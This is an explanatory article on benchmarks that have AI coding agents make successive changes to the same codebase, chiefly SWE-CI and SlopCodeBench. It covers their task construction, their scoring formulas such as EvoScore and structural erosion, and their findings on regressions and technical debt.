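# Long-horizon codebase evolution environments for AI agents

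## What a codebase evolution environment is, and which signal it is meant to recover

A codebase evolution environment is a sandbox in which an AI coding agent makes many successive changes to one piece of software and receives grades along the way. Each change builds on earlier ones, usually the agent's own, so a clumsy design or an unnoticed mistake early on can make later changes harder. Researchers built the main environments in 2026 in response to older single-task benchmarks, which give an agent one change to make on fixed code and grade it once.

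### How a single-task benchmark grades a patch

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop inside a program called a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the output until it signals that the job is finished. The software sits in a repository, a folder of source files with a record of every change to them. Each entry in that record is a commit. On GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, a contributor usually proposes commits as a pull request. A maintainer, someone who looks after the project, merges it into the main version or asks for changes. Most established projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

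*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned such records into 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The model gets the issue text and the repository from before the fix, and it writes a patch, a file that lists lines to add and delete. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch causes a regression, which means breaking something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass.

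Before the next task from the same project, the software deletes the model's edits and restores the human developers' code, so no later task builds on a model's patch. The benchmarks that followed mostly kept this arrangement. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java, for issues with images and for longer tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes another widely used version, a set of 500 tasks that humans checked.

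The tests can also be too strict. In explaining why it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI cites a task whose tests import a function by a specific name. A correct fix need not use that name, so many valid solutions crash on the import. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Better tests would fix these particular faults, but what happens to a patch after it passes is a separate issue.

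### Two patches with the same grade

A hypothetical shop has sold only in Britain and adds 20% tax to every price. Three separate files calculate the tax, one each for the checkout page, the invoice and the confirmation e-mail. The request is to start selling to Norway, where the tax is 25%.

```
# Patch A: the same lines pasted into all three files
if country == "NO":
    total = price * 1.25
else:
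    total = price * 1.20

# Patch B: one function, which all three files call
RATES = {"GB": 0.20, "NO": 0.25}
def with_tax(price, country):
    return price * (1 + RATES[country])
```

Both patches charge Norwegians 25% everywhere and leave British prices alone, so both pass the new tests and the old ones. The next request adds Switzerland, at 8%. With patch B that means one more entry in the table. With patch A the agent has to find three copies of the same lines, and if it finds only two, Swiss customers pay the right amount and then get an e-mail quoting the British rate. No test written for Norway would catch this. (Had somebody forgotten Switzerland under patch B, the program would have stopped with an error, which is unpleasant but hard to overlook.)

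Patch A creates technical debt, which is the extra future work caused by a change that meets an immediate need. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code that works but is awkward to build on from inherited failures, which are errors left by an earlier step and still present when a later step begins. The pasted lines are debt in the code itself. The wrong e-mail becomes an inherited failure if nobody fixes it before the next request.

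Some of the difference is visible without running the code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through code. It equals one plus the number of branches, such as `if` statements. Patch A raises it from 1 to 2 in three places, while patch B adds no branches. Numbers like this, which a tool computes from the source text alone, are called static measures. They are easy to compute and available on the day of the change, but they are only proxies, since a tangled function does little harm if nobody works on that part of the program again.

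A codebase evolution environment is meant to recover a signal of maintainability. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the standard that engineers cite as ISO/IEC 25010, defines this separately from functional correctness, which means giving accurate results. In the standard's wording, which the software-architecture site arc42 reproduces, maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. A note to the definition allows maintainability to be read either as a capability inherent in the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. Static measures suit the first reading, while an evolution environment aims to measure the second by having an agent maintain the code.

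Meir Lehman, who with László Belady began formulating "laws" of software evolution in 1974, observed that a program in real use must keep changing to stay satisfactory, and that its complexity grows as it changes unless someone works explicitly to limit it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an environment of repeated rounds of change towards a real later version, cites him for the claim that quality inherently degrades under maintenance. Lehman made a weaker claim, that code decays by default but upkeep can prevent it. It therefore matters whether an agent does any upkeep that nobody has requested.

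### What maintainers reject

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked to what extent passing the tests means a patch is acceptable to a project. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one each from Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection: the fix did not work, it broke other code, or the code was poor. They did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

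Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had previously merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided every score by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

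The comparison between two neighbouring models is more informative than the averages. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed, while many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with bad code. This was some progress, and it raised the benchmark score, but maintainers would still have rejected those patches.

Not all of the 24 points are about maintainability. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they failed to solve the issue, which a better test might have caught. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise after review, and METR explicitly does not claim a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. More importantly, a maintainer's verdict is partly a prediction that code, such as three pasted copies, will cause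 trouble later, and nobody in METR's study made the next change to test that prediction.

### What deployment shows, and when

In a live project, more changes follow, and debt then shows up as rework, as incidents when a fault reaches users, and as later changes that take longer than they should. Firms track part of the rework as churn, which is code that somebody rewrites or deletes soon after adding it, often within two weeks. Rework, incidents and delays make up the delayed maintainability signal, which is evidence about a change that appears only once other changes build on it. Chen and colleagues cite older literature that puts maintenance at 60 to 80% of what software costs over its life.

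Waiting for this evidence is less tolerable than it used to be when a model writes most of the code in the meantime. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (published on 4 June 2026, according to Nolan 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remainder includes code that other tools generated automatically. Its leaders have said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. All of these figures are the company's own claims about its own product. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and human review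 had become a bottleneck.

The same piece separates code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on. It reports success rates for whether the code works, with a Claude model as the judge, but relies on staff opinion for whether engineers can build on it. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. A measurement would have been useful, but even Anthropic, with so much at stake and full access to its own repository, published an impression instead. Its incident records do allow measurement, but only after incidents have happened. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

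A team that waits half a year to learn how well a model's code holds up will probably have stopped using that model by then. The code will remain, and a newer model will have been building on it. The newest model in METR's March 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the charts in Anthropic's piece three months later include six Claude models that came after it.

### The choices on which the environments differ

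An environment shortens the wait to hours by replaying or inventing the later changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests derived from the histories of 140 Python projects, and allowed two hours of tool execution per chain. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but 51% of the chains.

That contrast is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks. An agent that gets each of twenty unrelated requests right 95% of the time gets all twenty right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), whatever the quality of its code. The agents did better than 36% partly because a chain counts as complete if everything works at the end, which gives them time to repair early mistakes. A low score on a long sequence therefore does not show that early work made later work harder. An environment needs a comparison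 to show that, and much depends on how its makers design the comparison.

| Environment | Code a step starts from | Source of later requirements | What the agent learns of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI, by Chen and colleagues | The agent's own, after a real starting version | A second agent writes them from the tests that still fail | Indirectly, through the requirements |
| SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues | The agent's own, from an empty folder | Researchers write them by hand | Nothing |
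| SWE-Maintain, by Pan and colleagues | The agent's own and, separately, the developers' | Real commits and their linked issues | Nothing |
| BOBA-Bench, by Cuadron and Gupta | The agent's own, with human code as a control | A model writes them, mainly from the developers' tests | Nothing, or in one setting that the step failed |

How a failure can be interpreted depends on whose code the step starts from. On its own history, an agent works on code that contains its own earlier changes, while on developer history the code contains the human developers' changes instead. Pan and colleagues run the same later task from both, so the difficulty of the task cancels out and the difference in results comes from the inherited code. Cuadron and Gupta also split the agent's own history into code that has passed all its checks and code with a known failure. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues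 (2026) object to using human-built repositories because an agent that starts in one never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions. Their objection is reasonable, but most maintenance does not start from an empty folder.

Requirements taken from real commits are things somebody once wanted, but they also carry traces of the humans' design. OpenAI notes in a separate post on coding evaluations that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and can be too strict as a general standard. That risk presumably grows once an agent's code has drifted away from the original. Orlanski and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying only what a user of the program can observe from outside. Tests of behaviour, however, can hardly cover work that leaves behaviour unchanged. Pan and colleagues leave out pure refactorings, commits that tidy the code without changing what it does,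 and Cuadron and Gupta keep a request only if its new tests fail before the change. The upkeep in Lehman's condition is therefore never a task of its own in either environment, and the agent has to do it unprompted if it is to be done at all.

Most of these environments grade the agent's code with tests hidden from the agent. They differ in what they do after a failure. Some stop the sequence, so every later step builds on code that passed. Cuadron and Gupta continue without telling the agent, because an agent working unsupervised wouldn't be told either. When they instead told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Scores from environments with and without feedback are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

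Grading each step only on its own tests misses regressions. Grading it on all tests so far catches them, but one early error can make every later step fail, however good the later code is. Orlanski and colleagues therefore report both. Some researchers add static measures or compare trends. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), for example, describes having agents re-implement historical commits and comparing how fast indicators of technical debt rise from release to release under agents and under humans.

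Small samples limit what all of these environments can show, because long sequences are hard to build and each yields few independent observations. Cuadron and Gupta put the 95% margin of error at 5.8 percentage points for their own 280 chains, 15.5 for the 36 problems in SlopCodeBench, and almost 30 for the seven sequences in SWE-Milestone. They are comparing rivals with their own work, but the margins follow largely from the sample sizes. With only seven sequences, a ten-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

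## SWE-CI: repeated rounds of change towards a real later version

SWE-CI gives an agent an old version of a real Python project and up to 20 rounds to work towards a version its developers reached months later. Chen and colleagues, from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, named it after continuous integration (CI), the practice of merging small changes often and running the tests on each one. Its 100 tasks come from 68 repositories. On average, the target version is 233 days and 71 commits after the starting version.

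The average of 233 days is a span of the project's history, not the agent's running time, as Chen and colleagues explain on the dataset's page. The average of 71 commits also describes that history, and the agent does not replay them. It gets the starting code and the target version's tests, and it can use any sequence of changes to get from one version to the other.

### Building the tasks

Chen and colleagues searched all Python repositories on GitHub. They kept the 4,923 that had at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks), unit tests, a permissive licence and files listing their dependencies (the outside libraries they need). In each repository, they looked for stretches of history during which the dependencies stayed the same. They paired the first and last commits of each stretch and kept the pairs with at least 1,000 changed lines between them,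 which gave 8,311 candidates.

Software then built a container for each pair, a sealed environment with everything the project needs to run, and tried to run the target's tests in it. Only 1,458 pairs passed this step. The tests also had to start on the old code, and the target had to pass at least five more of them than the old code did. This left 137 pairs, and the 100 with the longest spans and the most commits became the benchmark.

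Because the dependencies stay fixed, both versions can run in the same container, but this excludes the common maintenance job of adapting a program when a library it relies on changes.

### One round

SWE-CI divides the work between two agents, an Architect and a Programmer. Each round begins by running the target's tests on the current code. The Architect reads the reports on tests that should pass but don't, traces the failures to the source code, and writes a document with one to five requirements. Each requirement names a file and a class or function, describes the problem and the expected behaviour, and sets criteria for accepting the change. The Architect must not specify how to implement the change.

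The Programmer reads this document and edits the code. The tests run again, and the Architect writes new requirements based on the tests that still fail. The run ends when every test passes or after the twentieth round.

Suppose the later version of the shop from the previous section sells to Norway and Switzerland and can issue refunds. The Architect might request the Norwegian and Swiss tax rates in the first round and refunds in the second. If the Programmer gets the Swiss rate wrong, the next report will include the failing test, and the Architect can ask for a correction.

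The instructions allow both agents to read the target's tests but not to run them, whereas most of these environments hide the tests. The Programmer must make only the changes that the requirements call for.

### Normalized change and EvoScore

After each round, Chen and colleagues count the tests that the code passes and convert the count into a score, the normalized change. With n(c) for the number of tests that version c passes, the score is:

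```
a(c) = (n(c) - n(start)) / (n(target) - n(start))   if n(c) >= n(start)
a(c) = (n(c) - n(start)) / n(start)                 if n(c) <  n(start)
```

If the starting code passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, an agent whose code passes 95 has closed three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. An agent whose code passes only 60 has broken a quarter of what worked and scores -0.25. The scale runs from -1, where every test that passed at the start now fails, to 1, where the agent has reached the target. Only the net count matters, so fixing 15 tests and breaking 5 scores 0.5, the same as fixing 10 and breaking none.

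EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average. For a run of N rounds with normalized changes a1 to aN:

```
EvoScore = (γ·a1 + γ²·a2 + ... + γᴺ·aN) / (γ + γ² + ... + γᴺ)
```

The weight γ (gamma) is at least 1. At exactly 1 all rounds count equally, and above 1 the later rounds count for more. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent that builds well should do better late in a run, while one that has piled up technical debt should fall behind. The choice of γ can reverse a ranking, as two invented agents show:

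| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

At γ = 2, the last round has more than half of the total weight, no matter how many rounds there are. Chen and colleagues describe the solved rate, the share of tasks in which every requirement is met by the end, as the limit of EvoScore when γ grows without bound. This is only roughly right, because the limit is the normalized change of the last version, which gives partial credit for a final 0.9, while the solved rate counts it as a failure.

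### Scores

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers, using the iFlow CLI harness. Most models solved fewer than half of the tasks. Weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds without finishing, while stronger ones finished early. For every provider, the steepest gains came in the first four rounds.

Among the 18 models in the first version of the paper, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the 2026 models improved most on their predecessors. The Claude Opus models had a clear lead, and GLM-5 also did well.

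SWE-CI now has a larger release with 226 tasks, along with recorded runs of newer models. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses runs of six of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6. It shows what individual regressions look like but does not report EvoScores.

### How often agents break what worked

Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no test goes from passing to failing at any point in the run. The rate is below 25% for most of the 20 models and above 50% for only two, both Claude Opus. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 25% is about 8.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 25% and 50%.

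Part of the gap in zero-regression rates may come from speed, though, because a model that finishes in fewer rounds has fewer chances to break something. If every round carried a 7% risk of a regression for any model, a model that needed all 20 rounds would avoid regressions 23% of the time (0.93 to the power of 20), while one that finished in five rounds would avoid them 70% of the time.

The ban on running tests probably makes the rates worse too. A developer would normally run the tests before handing in a change, as would most coding agents in ordinary use, so some of these regressions would have been fixed before submission. The rate also doesn't account for a model repairing a regression in a later round, which Chen and colleagues note on the dataset's page may happen. Regression rates are lower in FeatureArc, where an agent extends a single feature step by step, so the SWE-CI figures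 shouldn't be taken as a general property of the models.

For just over half of the models, regressions became more frequent but smaller over the rounds. Accumulating technical debt could explain the greater frequency. But a run ends once all tests pass, so the late rounds come only from tasks that the model is finding difficult, which would raise the frequency even if the code were no harder to work on. The regressions may shrink because the Architect's instructions prioritise fixing errors that stop tests from loading, and shared modules over special cases. Later rounds would then involve more special cases, where a mistake may break one test rather than the dozens that can depend on a shared module.

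Jiang and colleagues collected 453 versions in which an agent had broken tests that passed on the starting code, then got at least some of them passing again later in the same run. The versions come from 108 tasks, including 28 versions from GPT-5.5 and 97 from Kimi-K2.6. These counts are not regression rates, because they exclude breakages that the agent never repaired.

In poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, an agent deleted the code that puts line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. In pydantic-xml, which converts XML documents into Python objects, an agent added a call that marks an element as processed and also empties it. The agent placed this call before the code that reads the element's contents.

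These are mistakes about how existing code works. In both cases the agent broke something that the human developers had already got right. The same is true of all 453 versions, because Jiang and colleagues tracked only tests that passed at the start. The collection therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how agents treat code inherited from humans, but much less about whether agents' own earlier designs cause them problems later.

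### Tidier lines, lower Maintainability Index

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on two static measures. Pylint checks Python code for style problems and likely mistakes, such as unused variables. The Maintainability Index combines the length of the code, its cyclomatic complexity and the number of operators and operands into a score, where higher is better. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers' code on Pylint, but code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index.

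The two results are compatible. Most of Pylint's rules concern individual lines and names, so a long, tangled function can satisfy nearly all of them and still score poorly on the index. (SlopCodeBench has a more specific measure, structural erosion, for complexity concentrated in a few overgrown functions.) But whether agents seem to write cleaner code than people depends on the tool, so relying on only one could lead to a misplaced confidence in the result.

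On the tasks they solved, all 20 models also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues infer that the extra human lines went into abstraction and modular structure, while the models did only what the immediate requirement needed. They may be right, but the Programmer agent was instructed to do only that much, so reorganising a module along the way would have broken its instructions.

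The developers were not working only to pass these tests, so some of their lines may belong to features that no test covers and that an agent has no reason to write. Models also do not appear to write short code consistently. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were twice as large as human ones.

Because its instructions rule out the upkeep that Lehman thought necessary, SWE-CI cannot show whether an agent would do it unprompted. The low index scores are still a reason to worry about agents that follow such instructions, and many users give similar ones to keep patches short enough to review.

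### Whether EvoScore measures maintainability

The case for EvoScore is that each round builds on the agent's own earlier changes, so a shortcut taken in round two is still in the code in round six. SWE-CI creates conditions in which poor design could make later changes harder, using real projects and little manual work.

In SWE-CI, an agent can find out about later requirements in advance, because the target is fixed from the start and its tests are in the folder from the first round. In the shop example, patch A was bad because its author did not prepare for a country that nobody had mentioned yet. In SWE-CI, an agent that opened the tests while working on Norway could see that Switzerland was coming. The later requirements are the parts of the original gap that remain open, whereas in a live project they would include things that the earlier author could not have known.

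A rising score is also ambiguous. The rising agent in the table wins at γ = 2, but its three scores don't show that its design is better, and it may just have started slowly. An agent that passed every test in the first round would have no chance to improve, since the run would end there.

When Chen and colleagues increased γ, models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT series moved up the rankings, while Kimi and GLM models moved down. Claude, Qwen and Doubao models stayed about where they were. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers differ in how much they emphasise maintainability, perhaps because of how they train their models. The same pattern would appear if some models tended to fix fewer things in the early rounds.

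A score that flattens late in a run is not in itself clear evidence of technical debt either. Chen and colleagues sensibly attribute the slowdown after the first few rounds to the order of the work, with easy requirements done first and hard ones left for the end. They also report that models rank in much the same order by solved rate as by EvoScore, and take this as a sign that EvoScore captures the ability to complete long tasks. It probably does, but the similar rankings are awkward for the claim that EvoScore measures maintainability, because a measure of something beyond finishing the job should sometimes rank models differently from solved rate.

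The tests also determine part of the design in advance, because every agent has to provide the interfaces they call. The requirements then specify which file and function the Programmer should change. The agent therefore has fewer structural decisions to get wrong, and a design that holds up over repeated changes is partly the work of the people who wrote the target version.

Agents also build on only a modest amount of their own code. Among 131 completed Claude Opus 4.6 runs that Jiang and colleagues selected, the median patch for the entire run added 350 lines and deleted 26 across seven files, leaving the rest of the project as humans had written it.

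By default, one model plays both the Architect and the Programmer. A low score may mean that the code is hard to extend, or that the Architect misread the failures and asked for the wrong things. Each model also writes its own requirements, so two models working on the same task face different steps. Using one fixed Architect for every Programmer would remove some of this uncertainty. Separating debt from difficulty would require another control, such as SWE-Maintain's comparison of an agent's own history with the developers' history.

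Without such controls, EvoScore is best read as a measure of how quickly and reliably a model brings a project to a specified state. That is useful to know about a coding agent. Technical debt may well affect the score, but the score cannot show by how much.

### Handing the broken code to another agent

Jiang and colleagues used the SWE-CI runs to test something closer to what a later maintainer faces. They gave the 453 broken versions to two other agents, running on Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron, with three attempts at each version. A repair counted only if all the broken tests passed again and nothing else broke. The Qwen agent succeeded in 26.9% of its attempts and the Nemotron agent in 30.8%.

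Many failed repairs fixed the original fault but broke other tests. On a sample of 150 versions, GPT-6-Luna made all the targeted tests pass in 70.7% of its attempts, but it broke other tests in 34.0%, so its success rate was only 50.0%. In one attempt on the pydantic-xml fault, Qwen deleted the new call. The failing test then passed, but three others began to fail without it.

The researchers then divided each patch into a series of smaller commits, with a message explaining each one, and made sure the code could run after every commit. They also told the repairing agent which commit had probably caused the fault. The success rate rose to 31.3% for Qwen and 36.0% for Nemotron. Of the six models they tried, four improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. In another attempt on pydantic-xml, Qwen read in a commit message what the call was for, kept the call, and moved it below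 the code that reads the contents.

The broken code was identical with and without the extra commits, so the improvement came entirely from information about the code's history. EvoScore gives an agent no credit for leaving such a record. The experiment does not separate the effect of smaller commits from that of naming the suspect change, and the commit messages sometimes misled agents. One message described the deleted line breaks in poethepoet as redundant, and an agent that had already found the right repair spent the rest of its attempt doubting it. Agents introduced all 453 faults, so the low repair rates do not show that agents' mistakes are harder to fix than human ones.

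## SlopCodeBench: agents extending programs they wrote themselves

SlopCodeBench starts an agent in an empty folder with the specification of a small program, then adds requirements step by step. From the second step on, the agent has to extend code it wrote itself. The current version, by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, for a total of 196 steps. They ran 15 models on it. Unlike SWE-CI, where human code surrounds almost everything an agent changes, SlopCodeBench contains no human code, so nobody else's design can help or hinder the agent.

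The programs are mostly tools that one person might write, such as a backup scheduler, a password manager or a route planner for the video game EVE Online. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, runs a catalogue and leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. It credits 33 of the 36 problems to Gabriel Orlanski alone, so the order in which features arrive largely reflects one researcher's idea of how software grows.

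### Why the folder is empty

Orlanski and colleagues give the agent no starting code, so that it has to build on its own early design decisions. They specify only the commands or web requests that the program accepts and the output it must return. The tests check this output, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing. The agent could in principle use any programming language, but the published runs all use Python.

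The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. A test suite would reveal the edge cases, and Orlanski and colleagues want to know whether an agent works them out from the description. The later requirements are also hidden, which matters more for maintainability. In SWE-CI, an agent can read the tests for work that nobody has requested yet, whereas in SlopCodeBench it has to guess the later requirements.

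Between steps, the software clears the agent's session and installed packages and keeps only the program's files, so the agent reads its own code much as a new maintainer would. In the standard prompt, the request for a program that fully meets the specification is followed by "That is all you need to do." As in SWE-CI, an agent that tidies its earlier code does more than its instructions require.

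### One problem from start to finish

In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a program that searches source code and prints one record for each match. In the first step, the program searches only Python files, and each rule is either exact text or a regular expression (a notation for text patterns). The second step adds JavaScript and C++ and allows rules that apply only to certain languages.

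In the third step, a rule can be a fragment of code with placeholders. For example, the pattern `$X == $X` finds anything compared with itself, because both placeholders must match the same text. The last two steps add searches for a kind of code element (such as any literal value), automatic fixes with a way to resolve conflicts between them, and more languages, such as Rust and Go.

The early design begins to matter at the third step. A program built around plain text search can pass the first two steps, but searching for code fragments requires some analysis of the code's structure. In an earlier set of runs, the first version of GPT-5.3 Codex's program gave both kinds of rule a common interface that returned matches in one form. The new rules could have used this interface, but the agent wrote a separate code path for them. In one solution to this problem, the function that finds matches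 was 117 lines long by the fifth step and contained nearly all of the program's branches.

Sounder engineering did not guarantee more passing tests. On the third step, Claude Opus 4.6 compared pieces of text and passed 40 of 44 tests. GPT-5.3 Codex used the seemingly better approach of parsing the patterns as code, but its parser rejected some valid patterns and it passed only 36. By the fifth step, Opus passed 94 of 101 tests and Codex passed 88.

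### Structural erosion

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function gets a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

```
mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10
          ----------------------------------------
                total mass of all functions
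```

Erosion runs from 0, where no function has a complexity above 10, to 1, where all the mass is in such functions. A hypothetical order program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the orders | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Calculate prices | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Print the invoice | 5 | 9 | 15 |

Only the first function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 120 / 155, or 0.77. Splitting that function into two 50-line functions, with complexities of 6 and 7, reduces erosion to zero, although the program's decision logic stays the same. The split may well improve the code, since short functions are easier to read and test, but it is very unlikely to have removed every structural problem.

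Because of the threshold, a small change to a small program can move erosion a lot. If the first function had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, erosion would also be zero, but one more `if` statement would raise erosion to 0.76. An agent that cuts a tangled function into tangled pieces also gets the same credit as one that finds a good design. Patch A in the shop example has three pasted copies of the tax rule but no erosion, because each copy has a complexity of only 2.

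### Verbosity

Verbosity is meant to catch problems like those copies. It is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

```
verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines
```

If 20 lines out of 100 are wasteful, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, verbosity is 0.30. AST-Grep finds the wasteful lines by matching particular code structures, using 205 distinct rules by Snorkel AI's count. One rule flags hand-written code that finds the smaller of two numbers, since Python has a built-in function for this. Another flags data converted to text and straight back. Some of the rules are a matter of taste, but long duplicated passages cause the same trouble as patch A.

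### Solve rates

No model solved any problem from the first step to the last. GPT-5.5 did best by the strictest of three measures:

| Measure | What has to pass | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The tests for this step and every earlier step | 14.8% |
| Isolated | All the tests written for this step | 28.1% |
| Core | Only the core tests for this step | 66.8% |

Most of the strict rate can be explained more simply than by agents getting stuck in their own bad code. GPT-5.5 solved 29 of the 196 steps. An agent that solved only the first step of each of the 36 problems would have solved 36, or 18.4%, so GPT-5.5 must have failed the first step of at least seven problems, when no earlier code could have caused the failure.

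The gap between core and isolated rates suggests that agents usually build the main feature and then miss details. One missed detail is enough to fail a step. In the earlier runs, neither GPT-5.3 Codex nor Opus 4.6 solved the last step of a circuit simulator, though they passed 554 and 553 of its 557 tests, respectively.

Orlanski and colleagues traced a failure that carried over between steps in `execution_server`, a program that runs commands sent over the web. At the third step, Opus 4.6's version wrongly rejected simple values, such as a single number, as the content of certain files. It passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex's version passed 100. Two steps later, they passed 177 and 184 of 187 tests, still a gap of seven.

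Orlanski and colleagues see this as a mistake that later work builds on, and say that restarting from the second step would take less work than repairing it. They may be right about the repair. But Opus failed ten tests at both the third and fifth steps, so the 84 additional tests brought no net increase in failures. Although the error persisted and would have made every later step fail under strict grading, it doesn't seem to have made the new features harder to build.

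Some evidence suggests that small early differences between runs grow. For the first release of the benchmark, Orlanski and colleagues ran two OpenAI models repeatedly on three problems, 21 runs in total. The spread in test pass rates between runs of the same setup, relative to the average, rose from 0.12 at the first step to 0.31 at the last. They attribute this rise to early decisions that compound. Harder later steps may also explain it, because they lower the average pass rate, which makes the same absolute spread larger in relative terms.

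### What happens to the code

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last step, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with a loop that handled each of seven options by hand, with two branches per option, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The branches were identical except for the option's name, and a single helper function could have replaced all fourteen.

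The function grew more complex at every step. Each addition was small and probably looked reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who saw only the latest change might have approved it.

Verbosity grew mostly because agents duplicated code. Duplication increased by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns increased by 0.3%. Agents wrote individual lines about as well at the end as at the beginning. SWE-CI's agents similarly did well on Pylint but badly on the Maintainability Index. In the circuit simulator, Opus 4.6 wrote four copies of the same sorting algorithm. One was a general helper that it used in nine other places, but it never replaced the three older copies.

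### Comparison with 473 human repositories

Lehman observed that some growth in complexity is normal, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 Python repositories on GitHub. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history, 13,667 in total.

| Measure | Human repositories | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Rise in verbosity per sampled commit or step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
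| Rise in erosion per sampled commit or step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |

The averages for human code come from each project's latest version, and the increases for human code are medians. By these figures, agents' code is about twice as eroded as human code and erodes five times as fast. It is also 2.3 times as verbose, and its verbosity grows nearly seven times as fast.

The comparison of speeds is weaker than it looks, because a step and a sampled commit are different amounts of work. A step adds a whole feature to a small program. Two sampled commits from a human project may be years apart or next to each other, and either may change very little. Erosion would rise by about 0.15 over the 29 commits sampled from an average repository at the median human rate, and by about 0.12 over an average problem at the agents' rate. Verbosity would rise by about 0.06 in both cases. Reaching these totals within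 five or six features is a poor result for the agents, but "five times as fast" is only right if a step and a sampled commit count as the same unit of time.

Decay probably accounts for only a small part of the gap in erosion between agents' code and human code. Agents' average erosion is 0.34 higher, and a rise of 0.12 over a run cannot explain most of that. Their code must already be at roughly 0.6 after the first step. A single-task benchmark with the same static measure would have detected most of the difference.

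Code got worse more often in agent runs than in human repositories, and the gap was much larger for erosion than for verbosity. Erosion rose in 77% of agent runs and in 53% of the 196 human repositories whose first and last versions Orlanski and colleagues could compare. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of agent runs and in 68% of 378 human repositories.

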